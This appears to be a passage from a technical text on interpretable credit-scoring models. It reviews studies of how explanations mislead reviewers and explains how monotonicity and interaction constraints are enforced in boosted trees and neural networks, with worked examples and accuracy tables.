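These checks depend on someone noticing an odd pattern and doubting the first reason they think of. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested how well data scientists do this. They gave 11 of them a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, along with either the curves of an additive model or SHAP plots. The researchers had planted several faults in the data. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as if someone had filled in missing values, which produced a spike in the predictions at 38.

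Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. One of the other seven said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six kinds of problem, but rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and her co-authors then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw plots with rearranged feature names, which made the least important features look the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct plots, but they did not rate it as significantly less ready for deployment.

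*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners, using similar income data. One group had a boosted-tree model without ready-made explanations, and each of the other four groups had a different explanation tool. Everyone answered the same five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

| Tool | Correct answers | Average time |
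|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 20 minutes |
| Additive-model curves | 44% | 4 minutes |
| SHAP plots | 42% | 5 minutes |
| Interactive dashboard for an additive model | 41% | 3 minutes |
| Interactive tool with SHAP values | 42% | 5 minutes |

Participants with tools often chose an answer that looked obvious from the plots but was wrong. The group without tools read more documentation and wrote more of their own code, so the difference may come from this extra work as much as from the plots. Either cause would support having reviewers run their own tests instead of only reading explanations. More accurate participants also tended to be less confident in their answers, although the correlation was weak.

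Other experiments study people who use a model's advice, so they are only indirect evidence about people who correct models. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) tested 607 laypeople in an investment game and 153 property experts estimating German apartment prices. Participants worked without the model, with its predictions, or with its predictions and feature attributions. The attributions changed people's beliefs about which features mattered, but confirmation bias affected how, so misconceptions could persist and even accumulate. A credit officer who already holds a mistaken principle may likewise pay most attention to the explanations that support it.

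However, *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) found no strong evidence that explanations with two conflicting parts worsened confirmation bias. Participants mostly kept their first decision whichever explanation they saw.

Other studies also suggest that explanations can make people accept wrong predictions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 people, in which explanations made participants more likely to accept a model's decisions, including incorrect ones. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classifying news articles became more confident after reading a language model's explanations, even when its answers differed from the reference labels. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020)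 asked 150 crowd workers to guess which wrong label a model had given. Visual explanations made their guesses about 10% less accurate.

The type of explanation may matter. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), feature-based explanations increased over-reliance, while example-based explanations led to better decisions. Two recent studies found little effect. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that people looked longer at the area with the explanations, but they did not accept significantly more or fewer suggestions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the type of explanation did not affect confidence or trust, though some participants noticed errors when an explanation did not match the evidence.

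Forming an opinion before seeing the model's answer may give people some protection against being misled by it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants gave their own answer first, and those who had spent longer on it were less likely to let the AI change their mind. People without experience of AI often gave up a correct answer for a misleading suggestion. Specialists reviewing a model could write down the shape they expect before they see each curve. A modeller could also include some curves turned upside down. If a specialist finds a convincing reason for both a curve and its upside-down version, that reason is not evidence for either.

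### Rules as facts and rules as commitments

A more basic objection is that intuition should not be the test at all. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, point out that people often value machine learning because it can find relationships that defy intuition. A lender that removes every surprising relationship gets a model that agrees with its experts, including where they are wrong. The lender could also lose useful relationships of the kind found in the readmission model. Selbst and Barocas argue that judging whether a model's decisions are justified requires explaining how and why its developers built it, as well as explaining the model itself.

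One reply is that some rules are requirements for how a model should behave rather than predictions about borrowers. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* describes monotonicity as "a normative commitment rather than an empirical hypothesis", and excludes any component that breaks it, however accurate. Chen and Zhang's rule that recent conduct should count for more than old conduct is partly such a commitment, and so is the rule that paying later must not improve a score. Default data can only show how much such rules reduce predictive accuracy.

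This reply is convincing for those rules, but it does not justify every rule a lender might want to keep. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* starts from the expectation that larger debts mean greater risk, which is a forecast. Calling a forecast a commitment protects it from evidence without giving a reason to exempt it.

One way to tell whether a rule is a commitment or only a prediction is to ask whether the lender would keep it if perfect data showed that the prediction behind it was false. A lender could have good reasons to keep the rule about paying later. It would have much less reason to keep most of the 41 rules about Polish companies' financial ratios, because their purpose is to predict bankruptcy. Even a justified commitment can make a model less accurate, and the lender may then refuse some people who would have repaid. It should therefore record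 who chose the rule, why, and how the rule affects accuracy and refusals. This record would provide part of the explanation that Selbst and Barocas want.

A lender can also enforce rules and still discover patterns that break them if it trains an unconstrained model first. Caruana recommends keeping suspect features in the model and letting it "become as biased as it can be", then removing or editing terms after seeing what it has learned. The lender can investigate surprising patterns in this model and use a different model for decisions. If a pattern that breaks a rule holds up under every check, the lender should drop the rule if it was a forecast, but can keep it if it was a commitment and use the unconstrained model to estimate how much accuracy it loses by doing so.

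## Constraining decision trees and gradient boosting

A lender that decides to keep a rule can retrain its model so that the rule holds for every input. For gradient-boosted trees, this usually takes one extra setting. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, the three open-source libraries that Koklev tested, accept a list with one number per feature. The number is 1 if the prediction must never fall as the feature rises, −1 if it must never rise, and 0 if there is no rule.

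### How boosting builds a model

Boosting starts with the same estimate for everyone and adds trees one at a time. Each tree divides the training records among its leaves, and each leaf has a value that the model adds to the log odds of the records in it. To calculate that value, the algorithm needs two sums over the records in the leaf:

G = Σ (p − y) and H = Σ p(1 − p)

Here p is the model's current estimate for a borrower, and y is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise. G is the total error so far, and H is the rate at which the estimates rise when the log odds rise. The leaf value is

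w = −G / (H + λ)

where λ is a setting that pulls the values of small leaves towards zero.

Suppose a leaf contains 100 borrowers, each with a current estimated default probability of 10%, and 20 of them defaulted. Then G is 10 − 20 = −10 and H is 9, so with λ = 1 the leaf value is 1. The model adds only a fraction of this value, called the learning rate, so that no single tree has much influence. With a learning rate of 0.1, the log odds for these borrowers rise from −2.2 to −2.1, and the next tree is fitted to the remaining errors.

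To choose a split, the algorithm tries many features and cut-off points and calculates how much the two new leaves would improve the fit. A leaf with value w contributes

gain = −(2Gw + (H + λ)w²)

which is 10 for the leaf above. The split with the largest total gain wins.

### How a constraint rejects a split

Under a monotonicity constraint, the algorithm compares the two leaf values whenever it considers a split on a constrained feature. If their order violates the constraint, it sets the gain to minus infinity, so it can never choose that split.

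Suppose a single tree predicts probabilities directly in the four-cell example. Utilisation separates the applicants better than late payments do, so the tree splits on utilisation first. In the low-utilisation branch, splitting on late payments gives 0.10 without a late payment and 0.30 with one, which is the right order. In the high-utilisation branch, the same split would give 0.40 without a late payment and 0.36 with one, so the algorithm rejects it. That branch remains one leaf, and both groups receive 0.38 because they are equally large.

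The constraint guarantees only the order of the two estimates, so its effect on approvals depends on the lender's cutoff. If the lender refuses anyone above 0.37, it now refuses the applicants with high utilisation and a late payment, whom it previously approved and who make up a quarter of all applicants. It still refuses those with high utilisation and no late payment, because their estimate falls only from 0.40 to 0.38. With a cutoff of 0.39, the lender would approve both groups, including the one it previously refused at 0.40.

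Since version 3.4.0, XGBoost has explicitly pooled such groups in trees that predict several outcomes at once. According to XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, if the two leaf values for one outcome are in the wrong order, XGBoost gives both leaves the same value for that outcome, calculated from their combined sums. The other outcomes can still have different values in the two leaves.

### Why later splits need bounds

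Checking the order at each split does not guarantee the correct order across the whole tree. Suppose the root splits on late payments and correctly gives a lower value to borrowers without one (−0.6) than to borrowers with at least one (0.2). The left branch then splits on utilisation, giving −1.3 for low and 0.1 for high. The right branch splits on length of credit history, giving −0.3 for long and 0.7 for short. A borrower with high utilisation and a long credit history now scores 0.1 without a late payment but −0.3 with one, which reverses the correct order.

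Neither of the later splits uses late payments, so the order test does not apply to them. But a borrower with high utilisation and a long credit history now gets 0.1 without a late payment and −0.3 with one, so the tree breaks the rule.

The algorithm prevents this by taking the midpoint of the two root values:

(−0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = −0.2

The value −0.2 becomes the maximum for every leaf in the left branch and the minimum for every leaf in the right branch. The left leaf's value drops from 0.1 to −0.2 and the right leaf's rises from −0.3 to −0.2, so the late payment no longer lowers this borrower's risk.

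In XGBoost 3.0.4, the copy of *split_evaluator.h* for hardware programmed through the SYCL standard implements this rule. Both branches inherit any bounds from the node above. The midpoint then replaces the left branch's upper bound and the right branch's lower bound under an increasing constraint, or the left branch's lower bound and the right branch's upper bound under a decreasing one. The code also uses the bounded values to calculate the gain. In the earlier example, a ceiling of 0.4 on the leaf with value 1 would reduce its gain from 10 to 6.4, so the algorithm might choose a different split.

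These bounds make the whole tree monotone. Two applications that differ only in the number of late payments follow the same path through the tree unless a split on late payments separates them. At that split, the application with fewer late payments goes left, where no leaf is above the midpoint, and the other goes right, where no leaf is below it.

The ensemble is then monotone too, because the sum of the trees' values cannot fall if none of them falls. Multiplying by a positive learning rate and converting log odds to probabilities both preserve the order.

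Constrained training requires every tree to follow the rule, so it excludes ensembles that follow the rule overall because some trees compensate for others that break it. *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost* (Hu, Aramideh and colleagues, 2023) cites an argument that this matters little in practice, since boosted trees are shallow and later trees can correct a bias introduced by an earlier one.

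However, later trees cannot restore a real pattern that breaks the rule. XGBoost's documentation shows this with simulated data in which the outcome generally rises with one feature but also oscillates around that trend. The unconstrained model reproduces the oscillation, while the constrained model keeps only the trend, even though the oscillation was part of the formula that generated the data.

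### Looser bounds

The midpoint is safe but often stricter than necessary. Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020) developed two alternatives, which LightGBM now offers, in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*. In their worked example, translated here into credit terms, a tree first splits on late payments, giving 0.3 for borrowers without any and 0.6 for the rest. It then splits the borrowers with late payments by utilisation, giving 0.5 for low and 0.8 for high. The next leaf is for borrowers with high utilisation and no late payments, whose true value is 0.7.

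| LightGBM's method | Ceiling for the new leaf | Value it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.45, the midpoint of 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Intermediate | 0.5, the lowest value among borrowers with late payments | 0.5 |
| Advanced | 0.8, the value for borrowers with late payments and high utilisation | 0.7 |

The advanced method gets the right answer because it compares borrowers with similar utilisation. The rule requires only that a late payment not lower the risk of a borrower with high utilisation, so the value for low utilisation is irrelevant.

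Both alternatives need more bookkeeping, since a new leaf in one branch can change the values allowed in the other. After each split, the algorithm goes back up the tree. Wherever it finds a split on a constrained feature, it goes down the opposite branch and updates the bounds there. The intermediate method stores one minimum and one maximum per leaf and takes about as long as the basic one. The advanced method stores separate bounds for different ranges of each feature and takes up to twice as long in extreme cases.

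Auguste and colleagues measured smaller gains than LightGBM's *Parameters* predicts. It states that each step up "should significantly improve the results". They constrained three features in an income dataset of 48,842 Americans. Their best combination reduced the error by up to 1% early in training, but only by about 0.1% when the model was most accurate. They used small trees and expected larger gains with bigger ones. The intermediate method is still worth trying because it takes so little extra time, but LightGBM uses the basic method by default.

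The order of the splits also matters. If the tree in the four-cell example had split on late payments first, it would have capped the estimates for applicants with no late payment at 0.29, the midpoint between 0.25 and 0.33. Those with high utilisation should have an estimate of 0.40, but the lender would approve them because of the cap. Later trees could correct part of this error. To make such errors less likely, Auguste and colleagues proposed penalising splits on constrained features near the top of a tree, where they restrict the most leaves. With LightGBM's penalty set to 2, the algorithm avoids these splits at the first two levels, halves their gain at the third and reduces it by a quarter at the fourth. If the penalty is too high, the constrained features may not be used in the trees at all.

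XGBoost has a related problem when it speeds up training by grouping each feature's values into bins and considering splits only between bins. According to its documentation, a constraint may then reject every remaining candidate split, which leaves trees shallower than necessary. Increasing the number of bins provides more candidates.

CatBoost builds symmetric trees, in which every node at the same depth uses the same split. In the four-cell example, it therefore cannot refuse the split on late payments in only one utilisation branch. Koklev explains that CatBoost instead adjusts the leaf values at each boosting step to keep the model monotone. According to CatBoost's documentation, constraints work only when the model is trained on a CPU, not a GPU.

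### Interaction constraints

Two features interact in a tree when they occur on the same path from the root to a leaf, because the effect of the lower split then depends on the upper one. An interaction constraint limits which features may share a path. The developer puts the features into groups, such as payment history and current debts. If no feature belongs to two groups, each tree can only use features from one group, so the log odds take the form

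β₀ + g(payment history) + h(current debts)

This makes it easier to state the reasons for a decision. Compared with any given reference person, the applicant's payment history adds a fixed amount to the log odds, whatever their debts are. The lender can report that amount directly, whereas SHAP has to average over the orders in which the features become known. XGBoost's *Feature Interaction Constraints* also mentions that a developer may need to exclude an interaction for regulatory reasons even if it improves the predictions.

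A monotonicity constraint also fixes the direction of a feature's effect. In *Monotone models*, an online discussion that Garve started with the developers of the InterpretML library, a commenter from a regulated industry gave the example of an applicant who is refused because their total debt is too high. If the effect of debt were U-shaped, the lender might have to tell some applicants that their debt was too high and others that it was too low.

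Features within a group can still interact in complicated ways. To make each part small enough to plot, Hu and colleagues, who work in model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, allow at most two features to interact:

1. Fit an additive model and use its errors to find the pairs of features that interact most.
2. Train XGBoost with the monotonicity constraints, allowing only those pairs to interact.
3. Go through every leaf of every tree and add its value to the term for the feature or pair on its path.
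4. Move any effect that a pair term shares with a single feature into that feature's own curve.

The fourth step is necessary because a tree may split on two features that each matter separately but do not interact. In the resulting plots, one term can appear to break the rule even when the model as a whole obeys it. Suppose a late payment adds 0.2 to the log odds when utilisation is low and 0.6 when it is high, and that the two levels are equally common. The curve for late payments then rises by the average, 0.4, and the pair term adds −0.2 at low utilisation and +0.2 at high utilisation. At low utilisation, the pair term therefore falls as late payments increase. Even the single-feature curves can dip slightly, so the developer should check the rule on the complete model.

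Hu and colleagues tested the method on 15,000 records simulated from a monotone formula with interactions. The method had a test AUC of 0.725, the same as an unconstrained additive model with pairwise terms, but the unconstrained model's fitted surfaces wrongly decreased in places. The researchers caution that a constraint can reduce accuracy when the true pattern is not monotone.

Overlapping groups cause confusion. If the groups are {A, B} and {B, C, D}, XGBoost's documentation states that a path that splits on A and then B can continue with C, so A and C can interact although no group contains both. *interaction_constraints*, a page in the H2O library's documentation, also states that XGBoost does not check the whole branch, whereas H2O's own boosting algorithm does. But Hu and colleagues call XGBoost's documentation on interaction constraints misleading. A developer can avoid the problem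 by using groups that share no features, or check a particular model by listing the features on each path of its trained trees.

### Unordered categories

A monotonicity constraint requires a feature whose values have an order. LightGBM does not support constraints on categorical features, and CatBoost accepts them only on numerical features. A developer can encode the categories as numbers, but the constraint then enforces the order of the codes, as with marital status in the Taiwanese data.

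To detect the problem, the developer can swap two codes that have no natural order and retrain. If the predictions change much, the arbitrary order is affecting the model. The remedy is again to give each category its own yes-or-no feature. If owning a home must never be riskier than renting one, the feature for owning gets a decreasing constraint and the feature for renting an increasing one. Moving from owning to renting changes both features in the riskier direction, so the rule holds. A feature for living with family can stay unconstrained.

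### Missing values

The rule that more late payments never lower the risk does not apply to an applicant whose number of late payments is unknown, but the software still has to send that applicant down one branch or the other. By default, CatBoost treats a missing value as lower than every recorded one. Under an increasing constraint, an applicant whose number of late payments is missing therefore gets a risk estimate no higher than that of an otherwise identical applicant with no late payments. For income, where the constraint is decreasing, the same default gives an applicant whose income is missing a risk estimate at least as high as that of an otherwise identical applicant with the lowest recorded income.

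Numeric codes for missing data, such as the −9 in the FICO data, have the same effect in any of the libraries, because an algorithm that treats −9 as an ordinary number places it below zero late payments. LightGBM's *Advanced Topics* describes an option that can cause the opposite mistake by treating every zero as missing, which would put people without late payments in the same category as people without records.

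The developer can detect the fault by deleting a field from a sample of applications and comparing the new predictions with those for each possible recorded value. If deleting the number of late payments lowers the predicted risk, applicants may have a reason to withhold it. CatBoost lets the developer choose, for each feature, whether missing values count as the lowest or the highest. Counting them as the highest removes the incentive but penalises people who have no record through no fault of their own, so the choice is partly a matter of policy. The developer can also fill in a fixed value and add a yes-or-no feature that marks the missing records. The model can then estimate the risk for these records separately, although the estimate will be unreliable if there are few of them.

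### A correlated feature without a constraint

A model can satisfy a constraint on one feature and still express the unwanted pattern through another. In the discussion with Garve, Caruana describes a dataset with two copies of a feature, only one of them constrained. The model satisfies the constraint on that copy and uses the other to undo the constraint's effect. Caruana says this affects all learning methods. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* gives the same warning for any correlated feature and adds that the substitution can make violations harder to see.

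In credit data, the two features might be the number of late accounts and the percentage of accounts never late. Suppose late payers look safer in the training data, as they can when a lender approved only the best of them. With an increasing constraint on the number of late accounts, the model may learn a flat curve for that feature and lower the risk as the percentage falls. Adding a late account then lowers the predicted risk if the percentage is updated too, as it would be for a real borrower, but a test that keeps the percentage fixed will miss this.

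The developer can prevent this by removing duplicate features and constraining every feature that carries the same information. Garve thinks correlated features cause problems in any model, so handling them is up to the user. Caruana agrees that constraints during training are the best approach when every feature needs one. The disagreement is about models with rules for only some features. For those, InterpretML's documentation recommends fitting the additive model without constraints and correcting its curves afterwards, so that the developer can see the pattern first.

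Constraining all the related features still does not recover the true effect. If late payments increase the risk but the data show the opposite, the constrained model can usually do no better than ignore them. It then satisfies the constraint but underestimates the risk of late payers who resemble those the lender used to refuse.

### Pairwise rules

The standard setting compares two inputs that differ in one feature, so it cannot express a pairwise rule, which compares the effects of two features. The model may therefore still assign a borrower a lower risk for paying later. To find such a violation, the developer has to move a debt from the count of shorter delays to the count of longer ones and check whether the predicted risk falls.

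Chen and Ye solved the problem with a special neural network, but for counts in the same units a developer can also solve it by recoding the features. Suppose s is the number of debts over 60 days late and m is the number 30 to 59 days late. The developer can keep s, replace m with the total, t = s + m, and constrain the model so that the predicted risk never falls as either s or t rises. When a debt goes from 30–59 days late to over 60, t stays the same and s rises by one, so the risk cannot fall, as the strong pairwise rule requires. A new debt 30 to 59 days late raises only t, so it cannot lower the risk either.

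Recoding helps even in the earlier example, where the data included no borrower with one debt of each kind. An additive model with curves for s and m gave that borrower a risk of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for two debts over 60 days late. A model with curves for t and s fits the five known cells exactly if one late debt in total contributes 0.2, two contribute 0.3, and having any debts over 60 days late adds 0.1. It gives the missing borrower a risk of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, the same as a borrower with two debts over 60 days late, so letting the second debt pass 60 days no longer lowers the estimated risk. The new estimate is also closer to the true risk of 0.35.

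For three stages of lateness, the developer would use the numbers of debts at least 30, at least 60 and at least 90 days late. The developer also has to remove the original count for each stage, or the model could use those counts as correlated features without constraints. The method doesn't extend directly to rules that compare late payments with utilisation, because those features have different units.

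### Checking that the constraint took effect

Some settings can remove the guarantee without the developer noticing. LightGBM can fit a small linear model in each leaf instead of a single value, but it then enforces the constraints only when choosing the splits, not when fitting the linear models. The predicted risk can therefore fall as late payments rise within a leaf. A developer who needs the guarantee should leave that option off.

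A short test can catch such mistakes. A demonstration script from XGBoost trains a model with both interaction and monotonicity constraints. For every record, it then sets the constrained feature to each of its observed values and reports any prediction that moves in the wrong direction. The script changes only one feature, so it would not detect a correlated feature that undoes the constraint, or a broken pairwise rule. Detecting these problems requires the tests that change linked features together.

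## Constraining neural networks

A boosted-tree library enforces a monotonicity constraint by rejecting splits that would violate it. A neural network has no splits, so the developer has to restrict its weights or change the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. In *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) call these approaches hard and soft monotonicity. With hard monotonicity, the network's design permits only monotone functions, whatever weights training produces. With soft monotonicity, the developer trains an ordinary network but adds a penalty to the loss when predictions move in the wrong direction.

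### Non-negative weights

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes the total through an activation function σ. A whole layer computes

h = σ(Wx + b)

where W contains the weights and b the constants. Suppose that no weight is negative and that σ never falls as its input rises. If an applicant has one more late payment, every total in the first layer rises or stays the same, and so does every output of that layer. These outputs are the inputs to the next layer, so the same argument applies there, and so on up to the predicted risk. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) writes this out as a proof by induction over the layers. The constants in b can have either sign, because adding the same constant to two totals does not change their order.

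To keep a weight non-negative, the developer can train an unrestricted number v and use v² as the weight. Most lenders will want rules for only some features, and *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes how to do this. In the first layer, the weights on late payments must be non-negative, those on income must be non-positive, and those on a feature without a rule, such as age, can have either sign. All weights in later layers must be non-negative.

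Non-negative weights make the network less flexible. The most common activation function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), is convex, so its slope never decreases. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and so does applying ReLU to the result, so the whole network is convex. Each further late payment must then add at least as much to the log odds as the one before. An earlier example had log odds of −3, −2 and −1.1 for zero, one and two late payments. The increase shrinks from 1 to 0.9, so no ReLU network with non-negative weights can reproduce these log odds, however large it is.

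S-shaped activation functions, such as the sigmoid and tanh, remove this restriction because they are not convex. But they are nearly flat at both ends, which can slow training badly if the starting weights are poorly chosen. They also limit how high or low the network's output can go.

Two studies of COMPAS, a set of records of defendants in Florida, suggest how much the activation function can matter. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) reported an accuracy of 67.3% for a ReLU network with non-negative weights, while Sartor and colleagues reported 69.3% for one with sigmoids. Some of the gap may come from other differences between the experiments. On data about loan defaults, the accuracy was 65.1% with ReLU and 65.2% with sigmoids.

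### Min-max networks and lattices

A min-max network, a design from the 1990s, gets its flexibility from taking maximums and minimums of linear functions:

f(x) = minₖ maxⱼ (wₖⱼ · x + bₖⱼ)

A min-max network divides its linear functions into groups, takes the largest value in each group, and outputs the smallest of those. If no weight on a constrained feature is negative, raising that feature cannot lower any of the linear functions, so it cannot lower the group maximums or the output. Maximums produce convex bends and minimums produce concave ones. For example, if a is the number of late payments, min(−3 + a, −2.9 + 0.9a) gives −3, −2 and −1.1 for a = 0, 1 and 2, which the ReLU network could not produce. With enough linear functions, a min-max network can approximate any continuous monotone function.

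Training is harder because only one linear function determines the output for each input. The others get no correction from that example, and some may never be used. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) describes a smooth version that replaces each maximum with ln Σ exp(·), so that every linear function contributes. On a heart-disease dataset, Sartor and colleagues list an accuracy of 75% for the original design, while Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) list 91.3% for a smooth one in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*.

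A lattice stores an output for each corner of a grid and interpolates between them. With one late-payment feature v and one utilisation feature u, both scaled from 0 to 1, the formula is

f(v, u) = (1 − v)(1 − u)θ₀₀ + v(1 − u)θ₁₀ + (1 − v)u θ₀₁ + vu θ₁₁

The risk never falls as v rises if the corner values satisfy θ₁₀ ≥ θ₀₀ and θ₁₁ ≥ θ₀₁, so the developer only has to enforce these two conditions. In the four-cell example, the corner values for high utilisation are 0.40 without a late payment and 0.36 with one, which violates the second condition. A constrained least-squares fit would set both to 0.38, as the constrained tree did.

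A lattice with two grid points per feature has 2^d corners for d features, or more than a million for 20 features. Developers therefore combine many small lattices, but these models can still be large. On the loan data, Liu and colleagues reported an accuracy of 65.1% for a deep lattice network with 29,949 parameters and 65.2% for their own network with 8,502.

### Recovering flexibility with ReLU

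In 2023, Runje and Shankaranarayana kept the non-negative weights but divided each layer's units among three activation functions: ReLU, its reflection −ReLU(−z), and a bounded function. The reflection is concave, so the network can bend both ways. Sartor and colleagues later proved that the bounded function is unnecessary. Applying the reflection and then ReLU gives

ReLU(min(z, 0) + 1)

which is 0 up to z = −1, rises to 1 at z = 0 and stays there. By combining such steps, a network with at least four layers that alternates the two functions can approximate any monotone function.

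They also found a way to let the weights have either sign. Their layer computes

W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. As x rises, σ(−x) falls or stays the same, and multiplying it by a negative weight reverses that, so neither term can fall. Training can then start from the usual random weights. Sartor and colleagues report the following test accuracies:

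| Monotone model | COMPAS | Loan default | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 68.5% | 63.7% | not reported |
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% | 75% |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 86% |
| Non-negative weights with sigmoids | 69.3% | 65.2% | 89% |
| Runje and Shankaranarayana's network | 69.2% | 65.3% | 89% |
| Sartor and colleagues' network | 69.5% | 65.4% | 94% |

On the loan data, the networks are all within half a percentage point of one another, so a lender can reasonably choose the one that is easiest to train and check.

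Newer designs mostly offer other advantages. Krasnov and colleagues put a curve on every connection, so that people can plot each one. The coefficients that define a curve always increase, because each is the previous one plus a positive amount, exp(ω). The network's accuracy on the loan data was 65.49%, against 65.47% for the best smooth min-max network. In a simulation with four inputs and a monotone target, its median squared error was 0.01, while the same kind of network without the constraint overfitted and had an error of 105. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses the min-max idea, but passes each maximum through a small monotone network before taking the minimum.

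### Penalties on the slope

A penalty leaves the network's design unchanged. If A is the set of features that must never lower the risk, Liu and colleagues train the network to minimise

L(f) + λR(f), where R(f) = E[ Σ max(0, −∂f/∂a)² ]

L is the usual loss, the sum runs over the features a in A, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. E is an average over possible inputs, estimated at each training step from 1,024 new random inputs. The penalty is zero wherever the slope has the right sign.

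A penalty can only correct the slope at the points where training evaluates it. For example, take

f(x) = x + 0.3 sin(2πx)

Suppose a network learns a function f whose slope is about 2.9 at x = 0, 1 and 2. A penalty on negative slopes is zero if it is evaluated only at those points. But the slope is negative between about 0.34 and 0.66, and f falls from 0.59 at x = 0.35 to 0.41 at x = 0.65. If f is a risk score and x is debt as a multiple of annual income, someone who owes 65% of their income gets a lower score than someone who owes 35%.

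If x is a number of late payments, values between whole numbers never occur, so this f obeys the rule. However, a slope penalty can fail completely on counts. The function −x + 0.3 sin(2πx) has a positive slope of about 0.9 at every whole number, yet each additional late payment lowers it by 1. For counts, the developer should replace the slope penalty with a penalty on any fall from one whole number to the next.

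Evaluating the penalty at more points helps, but Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, show that violations can remain even when a network has only one input. They fitted increasing curves to 100 noisy observations, applied the penalty at 200 points and checked the results at 10,000. Of 100 networks trained with the penalty, 98 still violated the rule somewhere. The violations covered 0.6% of the range on average, compared with 24% without a penalty. A network that was monotone by design had no violations in 100 runs and fitted the data more closely.

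Some violations lie between the points where training evaluates the penalty. Others appear because the penalty has an effect only when the slope is already negative, so later training steps that improve the fit can make a corrected slope negative again.

Wiedemann and colleagues train a second network whose output is never negative and pull the first network's slope towards that output. The pull generally continues after the violations disappear. This method removed all measured violations in the 100 runs but made the fit somewhat worse. In a related test on convexity with four or five inputs, however, neither this method nor the penalty produced any network free of violations. Wiedemann and colleagues recommend a built-in constraint wherever one is available.

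### Training followed by certification

Certification provides the missing proof. Liu and colleagues train a network with the penalty, then have a solver look for the lowest slope anywhere in the permitted range. For a network with one layer of ReLU units,

f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

the slope for feature a is

∂f/∂a = Σᵢ zᵢ cᵢ wᵢₐ

where zᵢ is 1 if unit i is on (its total is above zero) and 0 if it is off. The slope therefore depends only on which units are on. The solver searches the combinations that a permitted input can produce, a problem known as mixed-integer linear programming. If the lowest slope is zero or more, the network obeys the rule throughout the range.

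For example, 2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has a slope of 0 below x = 0, 2 between 0 and 1, and 1 above x = 1. It is monotone despite its negative weight, so it passes certification even though a requirement of non-negative weights would exclude it. If the second term were −3 ReLU(x − 1), the slope above x = 1 would be −1 and the network would fail certification.

The complete procedure is a loop:

1. Train the network with λ = 1.
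2. Find the lowest slope for the constrained features.
3. If it is negative, multiply λ by ten, retrain and test again.

Liu and colleagues found that training usually left the lowest slope just below zero, so they added a small margin ε to the penalty. Their printed formula, max(ε, −∂f/∂a)², does not correct slopes between −ε and zero, because the penalty is constant there. Wiedemann and colleagues instead take the maximum of zero and ε − ∂f/∂a, which pushes the slope above zero.

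Certification also finds violations that plots of single features miss. Liu and colleagues found one in a COMPAS network for a defendant whose plots all rose as they should. For example, suppose a defendant with one juvenile felony and one juvenile misdemeanour has an estimated risk of 0.25. Removing either offence lowers the estimate to 0.20, but removing both raises it to 0.30. Each plot changes only one count from the defendant's actual record, so neither plot shows that adding the first offence lowers the estimate from 0.30 to 0.20.

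Verification took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer for networks with 100 units in the first layer. An exact answer becomes impractical with around 1,000 units, but the solver can stop early and report a lower bound on the slope. A bound of zero or more is enough to certify the network. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues certify two layers at a time. This method can reject a monotone network whose parts are not all monotone, so they apply the penalty to each part during training. A certificate covers only the weights and the range of inputs that the solver checked, so the developer needs a new one after any retraining.

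### Pairwise rules and Chen and Ye's results

Most of these designs enforce rules for single features, so they can still reward a borrower for letting a debt get later. For pairwise rules, Chen and Ye developed the monotonic groves of neural additive models in *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?*. The model has the form

f(x) = α + Σ fₚ(xₚ) + Σ f_q(x_q)

Each fₚ is a small network for one feature, and each f_q is a network for a group of features linked by a strong pairwise rule. In the credit model, the three counts of late debts share one f_q, and every other feature has its own fₚ.

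Training adds three penalties to the loss. The penalty for individual monotonicity is the one above. For a more serious count s and a less serious count m, the penalty for a pairwise rule is

max(0, ∂f/∂m − ∂f/∂s)²

The weak rule applies this only where s = m, and the strong rule applies it at every combination of s and m. Training evaluates the penalties on an evenly spaced grid, and the developer increases their weights and retrains until all three reach zero. But the printed algorithm, like the earlier version by Chen and Zhang, stops as soon as the smallest penalty reaches zero. Testing the largest penalty instead would correct this.

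Chen and Ye compared the model with an ordinary network and an additive network without rules. The table gives the test AUC:

| Data | Ordinary network | Additive network without rules | Chen and Ye's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit (Give Me Some Credit) | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.802 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.719 | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Survival after heart failure | 0.870 | 0.898 | 0.906 |

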